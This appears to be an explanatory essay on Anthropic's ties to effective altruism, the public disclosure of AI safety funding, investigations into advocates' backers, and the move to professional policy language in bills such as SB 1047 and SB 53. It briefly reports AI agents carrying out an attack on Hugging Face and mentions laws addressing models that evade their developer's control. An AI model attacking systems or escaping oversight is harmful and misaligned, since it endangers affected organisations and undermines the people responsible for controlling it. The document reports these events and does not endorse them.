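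Daniela Amodei's remark that she is "not the expert" on effective altruism is hard to defend. Critics cited her marriage to Holden Karnofsky and a 2017 wedding page that described the couple as excited about effective altruism. A defender replied that marrying an expert doesn't make someone an expert, which is fair. But she was answering a question about Anthropic's links to the movement. Her remark suggests that she knew little about it, which is very hard to believe.

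The remark about an "outdated term" comes closest to being false. One defence is that the Amodeis' main contact with the movement was over a decade earlier, when it was smaller and different, so the term may well feel dated to them. That explains the pledge, but not the fact that the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was on Anthropic's trust when the remark was made.

Critics objected to what Askell's remark implied, though nobody showed that it was untrue. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to give as much relevant information as the conversation calls for. Someone who eats a whole cake and then says "I had some of the cake" is telling the truth but misleading the listener. Similarly, a reader who knew nothing about Anthropic would take "I have met people here who are effective altruists" to describe a company like Google, where an employee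 might happen to meet one. They wouldn't guess that an Anthropic co-founder had written an essay about becoming an effective altruist.

A decent reply is that readers of the Wired article weren't deceived, because the two women's quoted remarks came to 44 words and the reporter had set out several of the ties just before them. Some defenders added that, in context, the remarks made the picture more accurate, because Anthropic isn't an effective altruist organisation. Critics answered that the candour came from the reporter rather than the company. The critics seem right to me about Anthropic's openness, though the reporter's candour also means the remarks did little to mislead readers.

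Two remarks in one Wired article are weak evidence of a company policy, and later statements are mixed. Dario Amodei's repeated denials suggest there was one. But in a later interview, Daniela Amodei compared her position to sharing some views with a political ideology without having "a political affiliation", which is more accurate and easier to believe. Some effective altruists suspected that ridicule of the Wired remarks had forced the change.

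### The case for keeping a distance

One effective altruist defended Anthropic by comparing it with FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, constantly talked about effective altruism. This helped his brand while the brand was good, but it hurt the movement when he fell. Anthropic, by this account, keeps about as much distance from the movement as it can while retaining some honesty. The movement will therefore suffer less if Anthropic has a scandal, and in the meantime the company doesn't have to answer for everything effective altruists do.

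The distance between AI companies and effective altruism also reflects real disagreement. Much of the fiercest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists, some of whom want the movement's job board to stop listing Anthropic jobs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, took the same 10% pledge as Dario Amodei, according to Takvim. Anthropic has little reason to call itself effective altruist when the movement is divided over whether the company should exist.

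Privacy is another reason to avoid the label. Some effective altruists thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page, while others thought it was fair because the person concerned has so much power. A recruiter for effective altruist organisations said candidates had turned down senior posts because they didn't want the movement's members picking over their private lives.

Most critics of the Wired remarks accepted that Anthropic was entitled to distance itself from effective altruism. They objected to the implication that the connection had barely existed, which makes the speaker look shifty and effective altruism look toxic. One critic suggested saying instead that there has been some overlap and that effective altruism is mostly a nice philosophy, but that it doesn't guide the company. That answer would still have distanced Anthropic enough to address the FTX comparison.

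Neither answer changes the fact that effective altruist charities hope for large gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff, which gives the movement a stake in the company's success. If an effective altruist group proposes a rule that would suit Anthropic, a lawmaker has good reason to examine it closely, however Daniela Amodei describes herself. These charities would also suffer if Anthropic collapsed. At least some of them have learned from FTX not to rely too heavily on one funder, as the head of one animal welfare charity told the Associated Press in WFTV's report.

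### Whether anyone believed it

By late 2026 reporters were printing the denials and then contradicting them. AFP's October explainer opened with Dario Amodei's statement that he isn't part of effective altruism, then disputed it in the next sentence. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in the New Indian Express, said that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to the movement. Dagens PS described the movement's way of thinking as part of Anthropic's identity. Transformer accepted that the Amodeis had distanced themselves but argued that their "very public entanglement" still mattered.

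The September memo's author, who doesn't work for the White House, wasn't persuaded either and named both Amodei siblings among the people who "built" the movement's network. That exaggerated their role. Dario Amodei was an early donor and adviser, but others founded the movement's main organisations. Anthropic couldn't easily correct the details after calling the whole subject outdated.

In April 2025, a month after the Wired article, the co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled a car journey he and Dario Amodei had taken as doctoral students. They had talked about investigating "what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". That phrase nearly defines effective altruism without naming it, so his account made the denials harder to believe.

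The record contains no clear case of a sceptic who changed their mind because of the denials, though the denials may still have had some effect. Investors may have found them reassuring, and without them some reporters might have called Anthropic an effective altruist company outright.

### Changing the name, or half of it

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving because, it said, people confused it with Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away their fortune. It had begun to raise money from other donors, and it reorganised its work into funds that outsiders could join, for areas such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare. According to Transformer, it seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and has raised over $300 million for global health and wellbeing from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The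 stated reason for the new name is plausible, since a rich donor might well hesitate to give to what looks like another couple's family foundation.

Coefficient Giving's change of name also dropped one that had featured in years of critical coverage, including Politico's 2023 reporting on AI fellows in Congress. The organisation may have wanted to escape that association as well, and the timing can't settle whether it did. But it still openly funds the effective altruism community, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, which an organisation trying to escape effective altruism presumably wouldn't do. The new name may still confuse a congressional aide who remembers the old one, but the change is far from a disavowal of effective altruism.

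Moskovitz and Tuna have also tried to distance themselves through action. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. This addresses the suspicion of a financial motive in a way that a statement can't, but the nonprofit's name is undisclosed, so outsiders have to trust that the transfer happened as described.

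Individuals more often call themselves "EA-adjacent". The phrase can be accurate, since the movement has no membership roll and many people are only partly involved. Someone may give to GiveWell's charities but reject longtermism, or work on AI safety alongside effective altruists without sharing their ethics. But someone who has spent ten years working in the movement and attending its conferences can use the same phrase, and a listener can't tell the two apart.

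Disowning the label also gradually damages it. Each person who drops it avoids some embarrassment, but the public then judges the movement by those who still use the label and by Bankman-Fried, who is still widely associated with it. This makes the label a little more embarrassing and gives the next person more reason to drop it. Several effective altruists described this as a tragedy of the commons, in which people take jobs, funding and ideas from the movement and leave others to defend it.

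### What makes a denial credible

Openly identifying as an effective altruist has a poor record too. Bankman-Fried did so more loudly than anyone, and used the label as evidence of his good character, which it wasn't. In 2025 an Anthropic employee wrote, more quietly, that he identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did. He considered the company vastly more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, but vastly less so than actual effective altruist organisations. He thought the Wired quotes were misleading on their own, though he sympathised with anyone facing a reporter in search of a damning line. His description concedes more than the official answers did, which makes it a better defence against the claim that Anthropic is a front for the movement.

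Reporters still cite Ben Mann's 2019 post as a tie to effective altruism, but they can't present it as a discovery because he disclosed the connection himself.

People can deny being effective altruists and still be open about their past ties to the movement. The 46th person to take the Giving What We Can pledge, three places below Dario Amodei, has said that the movement got too stupid for him years ago. He cites his early signature as proof that he knows what he is rejecting. Because he disclosed the pledge himself, a critic who finds it hasn't uncovered anything he was hiding.

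Dario Amodei could say something comparable with little risk, since the facts are already public. He could say that he took the pledge in 2010 because of global poverty, that he advised Open Philanthropy, that his brother-in-law helped to build the movement, and that he disagrees with it on particular points. Naming the disagreements matters most, because outsiders could compare them with his conduct. Saying that he is not a member means little, since the movement has no formal membership. The disagreements would count for more if he had stated them before the name became unpopular, because a denial made when it is convenient looks like a response to the publicity.

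Even a full account wouldn't satisfy everyone. Anyone who finds reluctance to use the name suspicious, as The Daily Beast's opinion writer did, will treat both an admission and a denial as evidence. Candour might persuade reporters and lawmakers with no stake in the matter. They will soon have better evidence than interviews, because they can watch where Anthropic's money goes, though how much they will see is uncertain. Anthropic has set up its new Public Benefit Fund, which is to receive 5% of its shares, as a wholly owned company. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities, but The New Indian Express points out that the fund, unlike a nonprofit foundation, doesn't have to file public tax returns.

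## Does publishing who pays for AI safety work calm suspicion or feed it?

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until late 2025, lists its grants online, with the amount, the purpose and sometimes the name of the employee who recommended the grant. A funder that does this can't be vague about its ties the way Anthropic's leaders were. Advocates hope this openness will also answer the charge that they hide their funding, since nobody can expose grants that are already public.

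Since 2023, reporters, a senator and online investigators have presented publicly disclosed grants for AI safety work as a discovery, sometimes citing the funder's own web pages.

### Politico's reports on fellows and RAND

The first big dispute followed Politico's October 2023 report on AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation. Each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would bind AI companies now. Open Philanthropy had also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers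 Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023).

The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Lazzaro described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but "covertly" is hard to defend because the funder had advertised for fellows on its own website in 2022. The advertisement, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, listed drafting legislation among a congressional fellow's tasks and called the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology one of the funder's top priorities.

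Open Philanthropy also published a grant page for the first group of fellows. It lists the cost, $2,869,940, and names all 15 fellows and where they were placed: ten at think tanks, three in the executive branch and two in Congress, including one with Senator Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three. The page gives an award date of January 2022 but no publication date, so it may have been posted after the advertisement.

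Politico's readers still learned something, because a campaigner on AI bias would have had no reason to search a foundation's grants database before meeting Heinrich's fellow.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that took over the fellowship from Open Philanthropy, replied that its donors don't direct its work. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start and that Horizon refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellows to influence particular policies. An editor's note in the interview names two other donors. That rule bars overt interference, but a funder who helps people with certain interests get into government may not need to instruct them. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest whatever the fellows believed.

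The fellows' record is mixed, which helps Horizon. One of them helped to run the government's programme of free Covid tests. Others have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article also found that fellows had worked on limiting chip exports to China, a policy many effective altruists support. By its count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken some too. So the publicity didn't stop many offices from taking fellows. This may have little to do with disclosure, since any office can use a free staff member who understands AI.

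In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI while taking Open Philanthropy's money. RAND's spokesperson replied that the organisation does research on important topics and then shares it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). That is a fair description of a think tank, but it leaves open whether Open Philanthropy affected which topics RAND chose.

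These gifts were also on public record. Open Philanthropy announced $5.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation from Matheny. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) puts RAND's money from Open Philanthropy at $16 million, the sum of the two gifts, and cites the funder's own grant pages in its footnotes.

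Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came from a Facebook fortune, and it had given some of that money to OpenAI. He had a better point about Matheny, who had sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic while RAND was advising on rules for the AI industry. But Cruz relied on a year-old source and wrote as though Matheny still held the seat, which he had certainly left by March 2025.

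Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. The official made them at an open Senate hearing, so some of the influence was public too.

Neither report seems to have much changed the behaviour of Open Philanthropy, which kept making grants and publishing them. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025, to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

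### What US law makes public

American disclosure rules vary by type of organisation, so two honest groups can look very different to a suspicious reader.

Charities must file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. It lists their larger grants to other organisations, but the public copy can leave out their donors' names. A private foundation such as Good Ventures, which is funded by one family, must publish both its grants and its main donors. Advocacy nonprofits, or 501(c)(4)s, can lobby without limit and do some campaigning, and their public returns needn't name donors either.

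Political committees face the strictest disclosure rules. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, but it must report to the Federal Election Commission everyone who gives it more than $200. If the donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, though, the super PAC can truthfully report the nonprofit's name without disclosing who funds the nonprofit.

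A searchable database with a paragraph on each grant goes well beyond what the law requires. Tax returns appear a year or more late, which is a long time in AI policy.

Horizon's funding shows how much legally required disclosure leaves out. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which run donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds take a tax deduction when they give to the sponsoring charity, then later recommend where the money should go. The tax return names only the sponsor. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors "span the ideological spectrum". That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it for nearly half the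 money.

### The hunt for hidden backers

In October 2025, David Sacks, Donald Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some AI safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

OpenAI had already looked for billionaires behind its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its conversion from a nonprofit, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from groups that had criticised it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven such groups.

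One was The Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, Tyler Johnston. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Johnston learned of the subpoena on 19 August, when his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston said OpenAI wanted every text message and document he had about its restructuring, and wanted to know which former employees and congressional offices he had spoken to.

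Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy served papers on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as he sat down to dinner. OpenAI asked for documents on any part Musk had in founding Encode and for messages with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". That is a reasonable question, which lawmakers should ask about anyone who lobbies them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon added that Encode had taken Musk's side early on and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is standard. But to learn who funds these groups, OpenAI needs a list of funders, not a record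 of every congressional office that a one-man watchdog has talked to.

At least one of the leads was very weak. OpenAI suspected another group, CANI, of a link to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

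Johnston replied that he had never taken money from Musk and would gladly have said so if anyone had asked. He said insurance brokers still refused to cover The Midas Project after the news coverage (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*). A jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not concern who funds OpenAI's critics.

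A public donor list may not be enough to protect these groups from suspicion. Encode's list includes the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015, so a determined investigator could connect Encode to Musk in two steps. But a ten-year-old gift to another organisation is poor evidence that Musk controls Encode, and the list lets a fair-minded reader see how weak the connection is.

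In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht points out that AI safety advocates are probably the most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents, which makes it odd that Sacks attacks them so often. He suggests that a feud within Silicon Valley and the advocates' own mistakes partly explain the attacks. If the feud matters most, disclosing more about funding won't end it.

### Mapping the network

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, people on X looked into who funded those who wanted AI slowed down and kept finding effective altruism, according to DataRepublican, a conservative data analyst. DataRepublican then announced a map of the whole network.

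DataRepublican claimed that effective altruists would be unmoved to hear that AI safety work is "circularly financed", because they want to run both AI development and AI safety. On that view, disclosure is no defence, since a published grant only confirms the suspicion. The theory doesn't explain why effective altruists fight each other so bitterly over whether Anthropic should exist.

A report from the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, shows how totals can mislead. The New York Post relayed its claim, under the theme of "AI doomerism", that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, called the coverage deceptive. The report put donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million. If that is part of the larger figure, about nine-tenths of the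 money went elsewhere, presumably to causes such as malaria and farm animals. Critics could still make their case with the $611 million alone.

On 29 October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, tried to show that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face attack to engineer demand for a slowdown. It linked the organisers of the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" to the investigators of the attack, then to Coxon, and then to Dario Amodei's September essay. The table groups these ties by type.

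| Kind of tie | Examples | How much it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Redwood Research's money from Coefficient Giving; Encode's from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Shared funders, which is a real dependence |
| Jobs | Ajeya Cotra, an investigator, used to work for Coefficient Giving; Page Hedley, an organiser of the letter, was a director at Longview Philanthropy | Shared careers and probably shared views |
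| Membership | Beth Barnes, head of METR, founded a student effective altruism society; Cotra co-founded one at Berkeley | Real involvement, mostly long ago |
| Forum accounts | Four people and one institute have accounts on the EA Forum | Very little, since anyone can open one |
| Private life | A marriage, a former romance and two old housemates | That people in a small field know each other |
| Political gifts | Steven Adler, another organiser of the letter, gave to a PAC that gets most of its money indirectly from Anthropic | Shared politics |
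| Errors | Jason Crawford as an effective altruist; Jaan Tallinn as head of the Future of Life Institute | Nothing |

The link between Adler and effective altruism is Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, where Adler once worked. But Crawford is a leading figure in "progress studies", a movement that wants more technological progress and whose members have often argued with effective altruists about existential risk. In 2021 he asked on the EA Forum for help finding the crux of that disagreement. Having a forum account is a poor test of membership in effective altruism, because it would count Crawford as a member.

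Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has given it money, but he had four co-founders, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have led it. Even with this correction, Encode is still tied to Tallinn, because he is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Some accurate statements in the article are also misleading. The Stanford Review notes that Hedley worked at Longview, "which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund", but he worked there from 2024 to 2025, and FTX's money stopped when it collapsed in November 2022. The article also leaves out that Hedley and Adler both used to work at OpenAI, which is a more obvious reason for them to help AI company staff write a letter about AI companies. It describes the letter as a call to slow AI down, but the signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

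A fair amount of the Stanford Review's case holds up without its errors and trivia. The organisations share funders, and several of their leaders come from effective altruism, so someone who hears from Encode, METR and Redwood in one week is hearing from connected sources. But to support its claim of a "premeditated effort", the Review would need evidence that these people planned the campaign together. Its closest evidence is that The Wall Street Journal published Coxon's interview 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. That shows he planned his publicity, as people with a big announcement usually do. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack that set off these events, and OpenAI itself chose METR and Redwood to investigate it.

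Most of this chain rests on things the people in it published themselves. It would be a mistake for advocates to respond by publishing less, because the records that let The Stanford Review build the chain also let readers test it. Readers can confirm Cruz's $16 million figure because the gifts are online, and they can see from the dates that FTX's money can't have paid for Hedley's time at Longview. Nobody can check who gave the $14 million that reached Horizon through donor-advised funds. If a reporter later finds an awkward name behind it, Horizon will have to explain the donor and why it said nothing.

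Naming the main funder on the first page of a paper or at the start of a meeting would be an easier improvement than publishing more. It would have answered the fairest complaint about the fellows in 2023, though it would do little to ease DataRepublican's suspicion.

### When one funder pays the evaluators

Disclosing a funder reveals a dependence but doesn't remove it, which matters most for organisations that check AI companies' work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. He has moved those shares into a nonprofit, but the answer to O'Leary's question about stakes in competitors is still not simply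 no.

METR, which measures how capable and dangerous AI models are, doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. If a company paid, it could influence METR, and people would suspect METR of going easy on it. Without that money, METR relies on philanthropists, and the accusers distrust the largest one in the field. Government money would avoid both problems but would leave METR exposed to officials who think effective altruism is a cult.

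Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. It received $97 million, almost all of its funding, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. When one of its researchers, Ben Buchanan, went to work for the Biden administration, Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed it every month. A map of donors would not show that taxpayers covered his salary.

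New money may not bring independence. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market, which Anthropic has now done. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies could then depend on what those companies are worth. An evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares would have a reason to hope its findings aren't too alarming. Relying on several donors with different interests would be safer than relying on one, even an honest one. Some effective altruists also suspect that large funders avoid public campaigns for a pause in AI development because these could reduce their influence inside the companies.

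AI safety advocates' opponents also have wealthy donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025, according to The Decoder. It opposes many state AI rules and warns of a "vast force" that wants to slow AI down. As a super PAC it must name its donors, and AI safety advocates cite those names as evidence that the industry is buying its own regulation. Leading the Future's allied nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. The super PAC's donors may sincerely believe that regulation would harm the country, just as Moskovitz may sincerely fear a catastrophe, but knowing who the donors are doesn't settle which side is right about AI.

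## What changes when advocates adopt the language of professional policy work?

Disclosure lets an official know who pays for the advice, but advocates still need the official to listen, and "AI might kill everyone" is a difficult way to open a meeting with a senator's staff. Many advocates therefore talk like ordinary regulators. They write think-tank papers, draft bills and place fellows in government offices. In meetings they discuss national security, audits (outside checks on whether a company follows its own safety rules) and incident reporting (a duty to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, as airlines must).

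Adopting the language of policy work is meant to answer the charge of extremism. Any legislator can judge whether a company should publish its safety plan. The plan is useful whether the danger is a rogue superintelligence or a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, so people can support a rule requiring publication without agreeing on whether AI could end the world. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the movement's donors spent a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and their grants trained people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

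### Two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models they controlled. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

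The bill's supporters described the danger in terms familiar to security officials. KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* lists automated crime, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. One campaigner for a worldwide halt to AI development complained that the text alluded to extinction only faintly, if at all.

The origins of SB 1047 were clear despite its careful wording. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had written the 2023 extinction statement. Yann LeCun dismissed the bill as the product of an illusion about existential risk promoted by a few delusional think tanks. Most of the opposition was more conventional. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid worries about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California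 AI bill* (2024). The bill still passed the State Assembly 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he didn't treat its supporters as cranks. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

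His first objection shows a drawback of the measured language. Someone who fears an AI more capable than people has an obvious reason to regulate the largest models, since those will probably reach that level first. If the stated fear is a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a governor can reasonably ask why a small model trained on biology is exempt. The sponsors could reasonably answer that large models are usually better at dangerous tasks too. But those who worried mostly about superintelligence couldn't give their main reason without bringing extinction back into the discussion.

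Wiener tried again with SB 53, which he presented as common-sense transparency that would leave room for innovation. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers of models above a cost and computing threshold | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | File a safety plan, keep the ability to shut models down, accept liability for harm | Publish a safety protocol, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
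| Danger | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, automated crime | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, a model evading its developer's control |
| Attack | It would drive out innovation, and its fears were illusory | It served Anthropic's interests, and its fears were a sales pitch |
| Result | Veto | Law |

The wording can't explain much of the difference in outcome, because SB 1047 was already sober. Wiener had dropped the demands that companies disliked most. Newsom had also asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him, and their 2025 report gave him something closer to the evidence he had wanted. (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to lead that group, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer, which accusers will presumably notice.)

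The weaker law is also more explicit about losing control of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Advocates got loss of control into California law by describing it on a smaller scale than the catastrophe they worry about.

Sober language didn't end the attacks. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. LeCun had called the people behind SB 1047 deluded, whereas Sacks thought Anthropic was cunning. Professional language is a reasonable reply to the charge of delusion, but it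 is consistent with Sacks's charge, since a company trying to capture its regulator would also hire lobbyists and talk about audits.

### Anthropic's statement of October 2025

The essay that provoked Sacks was dramatic. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, had written that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that people needed to master their fears to tame it.

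Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval and wrote that Anthropic and the Trump administration wanted the same thing. He cited a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and the use of Claude on classified networks. He mentioned one disagreement, over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. He defended SB 53 by pointing out that it exempted smaller companies, and answered the worry about falling behind China by asking for limits on chip sales there.

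Extinction and loss of control don't appear in the statement. Amodei wasn't exactly hiding his views, because a month earlier he had told a Washington conference that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly. But someone who read only the statement wouldn't know that Anthropic's chief executive thought this.

A 404 Media reporter wrote that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump" and that his statement was plainly meant to calm investors. The reporter accepted that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that talk of danger is self-serving because it makes AI companies look powerful, but thought Sacks and Musk were poor messengers for the point. The statement corrected some specific claims about SB 53 and political bias, but it earned little lasting goodwill in Washington, as the memo of September 2026 showed.

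### When measured language looks like deceit

Some of this method's harshest critics are other advocates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) claimed that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but give "the watered-down version of the message" in public.

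That is one organisation's account of its rivals, but other evidence supports it. Effective altruists discussed the tactic openly on their own forums for years. They talked about how to gradually move the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public will take seriously at a given time, by making weaker claims first. One person recalled an effective altruist advising him to stay away from an event with British policymakers because his views sounded a little too crazy.

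Such posts are easy to find and look damaging when quoted beside a sober policy paper. An accuser can then present the paper as what advocates say in public and the post as what they really believe. Daniela Amodei had the same problem when she called effective altruism "outdated", except that critics could accuse her of hiding a tie to the movement rather than a belief.

The objection goes too far if it treats every choice of words as a lie. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking needn't describe death from lung cancer at every appointment. Many people who work on AI policy don't expect extinction and worry about cyberattacks because of the damage they do. Leaving a belief unspoken matters when it is the reason for the request. If an adviser wants a rule mainly because she fears superintelligence, and would otherwise lose interest in it, a lawmaker who hears only about cyberattacks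 can't weigh her real argument. She could fix this by saying in one sentence that she also worries about extinction, though the lawmaker might then end the meeting early.

Keeping quiet has risks too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put odds of 10%, 20% or more on catastrophe. Newspapers had covered the extinction statement three years earlier, but people were still shocked, which suggests that years of careful language had left much of the public unprepared for what the researchers thought.

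### Saying it outright

In 2024 MIRI decided to state its views bluntly rather than adopt the language of policy professionals. It argued that audiences can tell when someone is managing them, and that only the full message will persuade governments to do something as drastic as shutting down frontier AI, which none has done. It accepted that officials might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but hoped to keep a reputation for straight talk. Its bluntness makes it hard to accuse MIRI of concealing its view, but also gives people who call the movement a cult plenty of extreme material to quote.

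ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has taken the blunt message directly to lawmakers. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote that a team of fewer than 15 people had briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year "without mincing words". By January 2026, more than 110 UK lawmakers had backed the campaign, including about half of those briefed. About 30,000 people had used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the US.

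*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI had 125 supporters in UK legislatures by 5 May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The review compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI gained supporters at about twice that rate, with around three staff working on Parliament and no contacts at the start. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the EU, did almost as well, with 87 MPs in a year, but it had rich and famous backers.

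The reviewers disclosed that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They report that half of those briefed sign, but this counts only people who agreed to a meeting, and those who think the subject absurd probably decline. In the US, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff", but the review counts only 18 members, so most of those briefed were staff.

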